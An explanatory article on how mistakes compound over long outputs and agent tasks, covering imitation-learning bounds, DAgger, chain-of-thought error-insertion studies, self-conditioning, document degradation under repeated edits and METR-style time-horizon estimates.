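The bound allows for the worst timing, with all the mistakes at the start. Even if mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected number of errors can still grow with T². Suppose a model has to write T = 100 identical bits by copying the previous one, and miscopies with probability e = 0.001. Each slip makes that bit and all later ones wrong until another slip reverses it. The chance that bit number t is wrong is about te, and adding this up over all T bits gives about T²e/2, or 5 wrong bits. The exact average is 4.7, since a second slip sometimes reverses the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen that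 agrees with this result, to show that quadratic growth can occur.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations of the task. It then performs the task itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore come to include the situations that the learner's own mistakes create.

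To see why this helps, let e now be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if it picks a different action from the expert, and then by at most u. Extending the learner's share from no steps to all T steps therefore adds at most

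u × T × e

If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, as a driver can when the car drifts towards the edge of the road, u is small and does not depend on T. With u = 1, the bound in the example above is 0.1 instead of 10. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again.

DAgger reaches this bound only if the expert is available throughout training and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The learner must also be capable of a low error rate on all the collected situations, including the awkward ones that its early versions got into. These may be harder than the expert's situations, so e may be larger than in plain imitation. The comparison between 10 and 0.1 assumes that e is the same for both methods.

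Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track the kart could fall off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. With a method from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

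In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from an obstacle at close range. DAgger's later rounds included such situations, and a learner trained on them got stuck less often.

### Better and worse than quadratic

The quadratic bound treats e as fixed, but longer demonstrations can lower e. Suppose a learner trains on n demonstrations of T steps, and the same rule determines the right action at every step. The learner then has nT examples of the rule, and in favourable cases its error rate e is about c/(nT), where c depends on how complicated the rule is. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most Te, or about c/n, which doesn't depend on T. If a failed run incurs the same loss whatever its length,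 the bound on the expected loss doesn't depend on T either.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster, Block and Misra (2024) with the theory behind this more favourable result. It applies to learners trained, like language models, with the *log-loss*, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the correct action.

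The calculation assumes that the learner can represent the expert's rule. If it can't, more demonstrations will not reduce its error rate to zero, and the total loss can again grow faster than T. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) develops methods for this case that, like DAgger, train the learner in situations its own actions lead to.

These results also count each action as either right or wrong, which makes sense for a word or a chess move. But a steering angle is a continuous number, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. The learner is then counted as wrong at every step, so e is 1 and the bounds are uninformative. For continuous actions, how large a deviation becomes depends on the error gain of each step. At a gain of 1.1, a deviation of 0.001 grows to almost 14 after 100 steps.

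Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a system where disturbances die out quickly with or without the expert's control. Their proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look the same to the learner. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would make the other system unstable. A learner that closely imitates the expert in the demonstrated situations must therefore destabilize one of the two systems. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. In a simulation of such a system, learned controllers did worse over time than random or zero control inputs, which caused larger errors at first but did not let them accumulate.

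The proof covers learners whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, with at most a fixed amount of added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that some techniques popular in robotics reduce the growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before it observes its surroundings again. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which draws its actions from a more flexible random distribution. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

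| Training method | Worst growth of the extra cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation with a fixed error rate | T²e | The learner makes mistakes at rate e in the expert's situations, and may never recover from one |
| DAgger | uTe | The expert labels the learner's situations, the learner can reach error rate e in them, and one mistake adds at most u |
| Plain imitation with the log-loss | None, if a failed run has a fixed maximum cost | Actions are discrete, and the learner can represent the expert's rule |
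| Plain imitation of continuous actions | Exponential in T | The learner's actions vary smoothly, and the demonstrations cover few situations |

Text generation is one of the discrete cases. A small error that doesn't change which token is chosen never enters the text, so it can't grow from word to word as a steering error can. Slight differences remain in the key-value cache, but they affect the text only when they change a later token.

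### Must long texts go wrong?

In a 2023 post, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, called language models "exponentially diverging and doomed". As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates it, his argument assumes that each token has an independent probability e of being wrong. A text of n tokens is then entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is the pⁿ rule applied to tokens. At an error rate of 1%, about one 1,000-token text in 23,000 would be entirely correct.

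Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens or more and still reach the right answer. Under LeCun's formula, half of such texts would stay correct only if e were below 0.007%. So either unrecoverable mistakes are extremely rare, or the formula leaves something out.

One reply to LeCun's argument is that many "wrong" tokens do no harm. A question usually has many acceptable answers, and a synonym or a different order of steps just leads to another acceptable answer. The rounding experiments support this, since almost every text diverged while average accuracy hardly changed. In LeCun's argument, e should therefore count only tokens after which no correct answer is possible.

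Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the risk is concentrated in a few *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They replace the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate of all the others, approaches zero as the context grows. In one study they cite, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If those are the key tokens and each has an error rate of 1%, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time.

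This slows the decay but does not change its form. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at any length, a 10,000-token text has 900 of them and is correct only about once in 8,500 attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing once the main questions in the text are settled. But they also predict that the ratio k/n is stable, which would mean that k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test. A token can also depend on distant context without determining whether the answer is correct.

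The strongest reply to LeCun's argument is that models can correct themselves. Suppose a text goes off track with probability e = 0.001 at each token, and an off-track text returns with probability r = 0.01. The probability that the text is on track then levels off at r/(e + r), or about 91%, however long the text becomes. LeCun's conclusion would still hold if every token carried some fixed chance of a mistake that later tokens could not repair. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often models recover from their mistakes, which experiments can measure.

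### Snowballing

Early experiments found that models often built on their own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, compiled three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so the models had the knowledge to avoid many of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models, having committed to a wrong answer, produced further falsehoods to justify it.

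These models answered before they explained, whereas reasoning models explain first and so can find a mistake before it determines the answer. But most requests have no single final answer, and a model writing a long factual text can still get individual claims wrong along the way.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured whether unsupported claims tend to follow one another in the output of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Part of this effect may come from topics the model knows little about, where all claims tend to be wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71.

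This restriction may overcorrect in short answers, because a mixed answer of only two claims can't contain two unsupported ones in a row. But neighbouring claims in a long answer often concern the same detail, so a gap in the model's knowledge can produce several false claims without one causing the next. A larger ratio doesn't mean that a larger model makes more mistakes. If a small model's risk rises from 40% to 43% after an unsupported claim and a large model's from 10% to 17%, the large model has the bigger ratio but is still far more reliable. Comparing what a model writes with and without an inserted mistake gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In tasks with many turns, the effect of earlier mistakes on later ones is called *self-conditioning*.

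### Inserting errors into a chain of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, along with science and logic problems. They cut each model's own correct chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase or one step written by another model. Others inserted random characters or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The most hostile inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the beginning of a chain of thought about something else. The model then continued eight times from the altered text.

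The models usually recovered. Most reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem, whatever the change. Larger models recovered more often than smaller ones, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Related tests show that reasoning models have become better at finding mistakes. GPT-4 located the first error in a chain of arithmetic in 44% of cases, while o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did so in 91%. For errors in sorting words, the figures were 35% and 64%.

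These results may overstate the models' robustness. Counting a problem as passed after five correct continuations hides moderate losses. If a change lowered the chance of a correct continuation from 98% to 80%, about 94% of problems would still pass. The tests also used problems the models could already solve and false steps written by another model. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice, since they come from gaps in the knowledge it would need to correct them.

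Some of the inserted errors may also not have been errors. In the paper's example, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step represents the new number as 500 plus the original and repeats this condition. Both are correct and lead directly to the solution, 64. Such cases would count as recoveries even though there was no error to recover from, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

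Mistakes at the beginning seem harder to overcome. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) inserted a wrong first step into the reasoning of several open models, and most lost between 3.7% and 11.4% in accuracy. Closed models are hard to test this way because their interfaces generally don't let researchers write inside the chain of thought. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also started the reasoning with text the model had not written, then let the model continue. Von Recum and colleagues report that models had difficulty recovering from these misleading beginnings, but they consider the test less realistic than theirs because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning. An early mistake can spoil more later steps, as in the T² calculation, and leaves the model less correct work to fall back on.

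A model can reach a correct answer without repairing its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often gave the right answer even though the preceding chain of thought remained wrong. Every new token can attend to the original question as well as to the faulty steps, so the model can work out the answer again without using those steps. An agent that has overwritten a file no longer has the original to work from. To distinguish answers that came from corrected reasoning from those worked out again from the question, the researchers designed several variants of the test. One ended the reasoning immediately after the inserted error. Another hid the question, so the model had to answer from the faulty reasoning alone.

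When models correct themselves in writing, they often begin with expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues found that some of their changes to a model's reasoning triggered such phrases, which supported recovery. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy, even though the content stayed the same. The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery. But paraphrasing also replaces the model's own text with text it would not have written, so exposure bias may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

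Training may account for much of the difference between reasoning models and their predecessors. Many reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which they write solutions and receive a reward for correct answers. They therefore practise on texts that contain their own mistakes, as a DAgger learner does, but with a reward instead of an expert's corrections. Engineers can also add mistakes deliberately. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly updates an internal state as it solves a problem. During training, the researchers occasionally corrupted random parts of that state, so the model had to learn to find and correct wrong values before it continued.

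Recovery also takes extra tokens. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the chain of thought more than 200% longer. A model with a fixed output limit may therefore run out of tokens before it gets back to the right answer.

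## How per-step mistakes limit the length of task an agent can finish

A model that slips in its chain of thought can often go back to the question and work out the answer again. An agent may already have acted on the slip, so on a long task it matters how many steps the agent can take before its first mistake. The pⁿ rule gives an estimate. The horizon length, given earlier for a 50% chance of success, follows for any required success rate s from solving pᴴ = s:

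H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from the usual assumptions of constant accuracy, independence and no recovery, then measures how far real models depart from those assumptions.

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
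| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*Horizon length in steps, for three required success rates.*

When step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon at 50% success is about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so it is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

Tests made of short tasks can therefore understate progress. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, step accuracy might rise from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. The gains shrink each time, but the horizon doubles from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could explain why benchmark scores are improving more slowly even though the evaluation organisation METR has found exponential growth in the length of tasks agents complete, measured in human working time.

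The same sensitivity makes a long horizon hard to predict from a short test. If an agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 independent steps, the best estimate of its horizon is 69 steps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 140.

### A task with nothing to plan

An agent can fail at a long task because its plan is bad or because it makes mistakes carrying out a good one. To study the second kind of failure alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it is given one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

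The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was well above 95.5%.

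The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an inherited error can't explain the decline.

The errors seem to come from keeping track of a changing state while doing something else, not from the arithmetic. Models made almost no errors over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

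Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no more knowledge on turn 50 than on turn 1. Sinha and colleagues mention redundant circuits inside large models as a possible reason. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model helped only slightly, so this simpler kind of redundancy does not substitute for a larger model.

### Long contexts and earlier mistakes

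During such a run, the context gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the model's earlier answers and then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. In one version, all the earlier answers were correct, so any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. In the others, they made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong.

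Both causes lowered accuracy. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the gap was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, including in the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. This is the clearest evidence of self-conditioning because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so a hard stretch of the task can't have caused both the earlier and the later mistakes.

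Sinha and colleagues relate the effect to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow good examples, but after many wrong totals, another wrong total is also a likely continuation.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the software deletes earlier reasoning from the context, which may make each turn more independent of the last. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the words, which were all still in the context.

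Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have this benefit, but that test is less conclusive because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning to match the answers they had changed.

How often self-conditioning causes failures in real tasks is much less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). In many of these cases, the agent was repeating an action that had already failed. It may have been imitating its own history, or it may not have found anything better to try, and a reader can't tell which from the record.

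### How far models got in 2025

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and measured how many a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tried, including DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

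By the horizon formula, these lengths correspond to one mistake in about 540, 1,700, 1,900 and 9,800 steps. A test of a few hundred separate additions could hardly have distinguished the four models. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures don't describe current systems. An agent with access to code would also use a short program for this task.

Steps can also vary in size, so a horizon of 100 steps means little without a description of the steps. When the researchers split the same number of additions into turns in different ways, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did well with very short or very long turns and badly with medium ones.

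### The shape of the decline

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether success falls as pⁿ predicts, using 10,664 runs of nine models, most of which date from 2024. In three of its tasks, the model is given a series of instructions for updating several account balances, following a variable through repeated reassignments, or editing a short string. The fourth task is closer to an agent's work. The model uses tool calls to follow a hidden chain of nodes, and it has to inspect each node to learn where the next one is.

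Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: geometric decline (pⁿ), a sudden drop at a threshold, and a straight line. Geometric decline fitted best in 28 cases, so pⁿ is a reasonable first guess for tasks like these. However, each fit used at most five data points, and the best of the three curves can still fit poorly.

Geometric decline often fits the tool-calling task badly. If success declined geometrically, doubling the length of the task would square the success rate, so squaring the rate at 8 steps would predict the rate at 16.

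| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | pⁿ prediction for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

*Success of four models at following a hidden chain, with a prediction calculated from the 8-step result.*

Every success rate in Mittal's results for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per figure, so the gap for DeepSeek-V3 could be chance. The drop from 87% to 13% is much harder to explain that way. Part of the cause may be output that the harness could not read as a valid action. This happened at least once in 21% of all runs, and more often in longer tasks.

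Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, rises during a run. That doesn't follow unless steps are scored without penalizing them for earlier errors, as in the running-sum experiment, and Mittal doesn't say whether they are. Suppose instead that a step counts as correct only if the resulting state is correct, and that agents rarely recover from errors. If 5% of the agents still on track go wrong at each step, step accuracy falls from 95% at the first step to about 60% at the tenth, even though the hazard is constant.

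### An average that misleads

From these measurements, Mittal projects how often agents would succeed at tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks. With an average step accuracy of 0.61, the projected success rate is 42% for 8 steps, 30% for 30 steps and 24% for 100 steps. Mittal can't have calculated these rates by raising 0.61 to the number of steps, because that would give about 2% for 8 steps and effectively zero for 100.

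The paper does not explain the calculation, but the numbers make sense if Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. Suppose one agent has a step accuracy of 100% and another has 22%, for an average of 61%. On an 8-step task, the first always succeeds and the second almost never does, so their average success rate is about 50%.

If this reconstruction is right, the projected 24% success rate at 100 steps would mean that roughly a quarter of the combinations almost never fail and nearly all the others almost always do. The average would then be a poor guide to whether a particular agent can do a particular job.

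### Is it the number of steps or the length of the context?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) points out that researchers often confuse the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and the information a system keeps from one step or session to the next. A harness can help a model with a short context work through a task of many steps by summarizing what has happened, but the summary may leave out something important.

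Mittal tried to separate the first two by giving models the same instructions in three ways. In the natural condition, instructions arrived one per turn and the model saw the whole history. The compressed condition also gave one instruction per turn, but the model saw only recent turns and a carried-over state. The single-message condition gave all the instructions at once. Each doubling of the number of instructions reduced the odds of success by about 36% in the natural condition, 50% in the compressed condition and 33% in the single-message condition. The difference between the natural and single-message conditions was not statistically significant.

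Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The compressed condition can't support this because it removed information as well as length. Mittal acknowledges in the discussion that it cut earlier model output that the model might have needed. The single-message condition is better evidence that having many turns is not the main problem, but adding instructions to a message also makes it longer.

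In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, the model kept going for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. The model needs only the last total and the new word, so older turns add nothing except mistakes. Whether shortening the context helps depends on whether the task requires the information that is removed. To report one of several account balances, for example, a model may need a number from much earlier.

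The edited histories are the best available evidence on why longer tasks fail more often. More steps mean more chances to fail, regardless of the context. A longer context also made each step more likely to fail, mainly for the smaller models. Having the model's own mistakes in the context increased that likelihood further, unless the model was thinking.

### Tasks measured in human time

Steps are harder to count in real work than in an artificial task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, instead sorted 396 tasks by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long), and more than 2 hours (very long). The tasks came from software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, average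 success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

Khanal and colleagues say that success rates fall faster than pⁿ predicts, counting a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. In their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33%, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 29%.

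The models' average success rate on long tasks was 50.5%, higher than the predicted 0.763⁴, or 34%. Averaging over such different models exaggerates the gap, as in the example of the two agents, but explains only part of it. Predicting each model's success separately gives a mean of 46%, and eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than their own prediction. Success on very long tasks was, if anything, slightly higher than on long ones, which no version of pⁿ would predict if those tasks really had more steps.

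The longer tasks may not have needed more steps, which is the main weakness of the comparison in either direction. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a programming task of the same human length needs 15 to 25. The scores follow this pattern. With credit for partly finished work, programming scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some long runs also ended at a limit on steps or tokens, which is a different kind of failure from a mistake.

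The theoretical argument for faster decline contains an error. Khanal and colleagues assume that failures at different steps are positively correlated, and derive a lower success rate than if the steps were independent. But positive correlation makes it more likely that every step succeeds, as it did for the agent in the introduction for which half of the tasks were easy.

They also report, as evidence of correlated errors, that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. A simpler explanation is that the first part of a long task tends to be harder.

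The researchers also report that the strongest models "melt down" most often, in up to 19% of runs on very long tasks. They count a meltdown when the tool calls in a window of five are unusually varied, which at their threshold means about four different tools. This test would flag a competent agent that searches, reads, edits and runs a test, but would miss one stuck in a loop with a single tool. The researchers have not yet checked the measure against human-labelled runs, so the finding may reflect only that better models use more tools.

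### Damage that builds up in a document

Success rates count a task as passed or failed, but an agent can finish every step and still leave the work slightly damaged. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to music notation.

In their method, a model makes a substantial change to a real document, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and is then told to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the result with the original and need no separate answer key. They wrote a comparison program for each kind of document, so that reordering a recipe's ingredients doesn't lower the score but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a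 lot. They chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and started a new session for every edit. Because the model never saw its earlier conversation, errors could reach later edits only through the document.

All 19 models damaged the documents. Three of the strongest models of early 2026 show the pattern:

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Score after 10 | First score to the 10th power |
|---|---|---|---|
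| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

*How much of the original document survived, on average.*

Every model kept more of the document than geometric decline from its first score would predict. These scores measure surviving content rather than the chance of a faultless run, so pⁿ need not apply to them. The mix of documents also matters, because some kinds survive almost intact while others deteriorate quickly. Finally, most documents had fewer than ten available edits, so later rounds repeated earlier ones, and a repeated edit can't lose the same information twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first round trip and nothing in the last.

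Again, early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. The models mostly used the tools to write out whole files, which carries the same risk of accidental changes as answering directly.

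Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss below 1% for Python, compared with roughly 19 to 34% for strong models across all the documents tested.

They published these notes partly to correct overly broad readings of the paper. They write that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and doesn't measure whether a task was completed or the user was satisfied. They also used simple tools, whereas commercial products may check each edit or use software made for the type of document. These caveats are fair, but the result still applies to anyone who pastes a document into a chat window, asks for one change after another and doesn't compare versions.

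### Tasks that get longer by design

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs. In all four areas, success dropped sharply beyond a certain length. The drop came after very little lengthening for web tasks, and later for operating-system and database tasks.

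Success rates fell most steeply on the robot tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest ones and in 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels. If each level had added one more part as difficult as the first, pⁿ would predict 86%, 79% and 74%. But the model had to write the entire plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not see a dropped cube and pick it up again. A plan for several cubes also has to keep the arms from disturbing cubes already in place. These results show that longer plans are harder to write, which is a different problem from an agent making mistakes one step at a time.

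On the web and operating-system tasks, the initial drop looks larger than it is because Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a preliminary run. A task that the model solves 70% of the time will probably get into the set, and the model will then fail it 30% of the time even at its original length.

They also used a language model to sort the failures by cause. About 72% arose during the run, from bad plans, misread instructions, changes in the environment or accumulated earlier errors. The rest involved limited memory, forgotten instructions or false assumptions. In one example of an accumulated error, a database agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table. Every later analysis uses that table, so the totals are too high even though each later query is correct. On a sample of 40 failures, the model's labels agreed well with one human expert's,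 and better than two experts agreed with each other.

Bad plans were among the most common causes of failure, so an agent that executed every step perfectly would still fail at many realistic tasks. The running-sum task leaves out planning by design, so it doesn't measure these failures.

### Which departures from pⁿ are established

The best-supported departure from constant step accuracy is that accuracy can fall during a run. Sinha and colleagues showed this in an experiment where models kept a running total and answered without thinking, and found that the models' own mistakes were part of the cause. They found no such effect of past mistakes in thinking models. It is an open question whether the effect appears when a thinking agent works for hours on files it has changed.

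Averages over a mix of easy and hard tasks fall more slowly than pⁿ with an average p, as they did for all 19 models on DELEGATE-52 and most models in Khanal and colleagues' study. Any such mix behaves this way, so the slower decline needs no special explanation and gives no reason to expect slow decline on a single hard task.

The evidence that success rates fall faster than pⁿ is weaker. This happened in some models that followed a hidden chain with tools, and in robot plans written in advance, but the samples were small and the longer robot tasks were also of a harder kind. There is no good evidence that it happens in agents generally.

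Using pⁿ to extrapolate from a short test can overestimate or underestimate an agent's chance of finishing a 200-step job. Models with nearly identical scores on short tasks ended up 16 points apart on documents. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B also scored nearly the same on short tasks but ended up 20 points apart on very long ones. The only dependable way to find out whether an agent can handle a 200-step job is to run it on jobs of about that length.

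## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task

An agent that fails half of its 200-step jobs may be equally likely to fail at every step, or it may fail mostly near the beginning or the end. As jobs get longer, the success rate falls faster than the pⁿ rule predicts if the risk of failure at each step rises during a job, and more slowly if that risk falls. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, not by the number of steps.

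### How METR derives a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half of the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

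P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, close to METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for an hour.

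METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks about a working week long. The dispute over whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task rests on METR's earlier data.

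The same two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement from the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though no result had become worse.

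### Half-lives and Weibull curves

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in the pⁿ rule but with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

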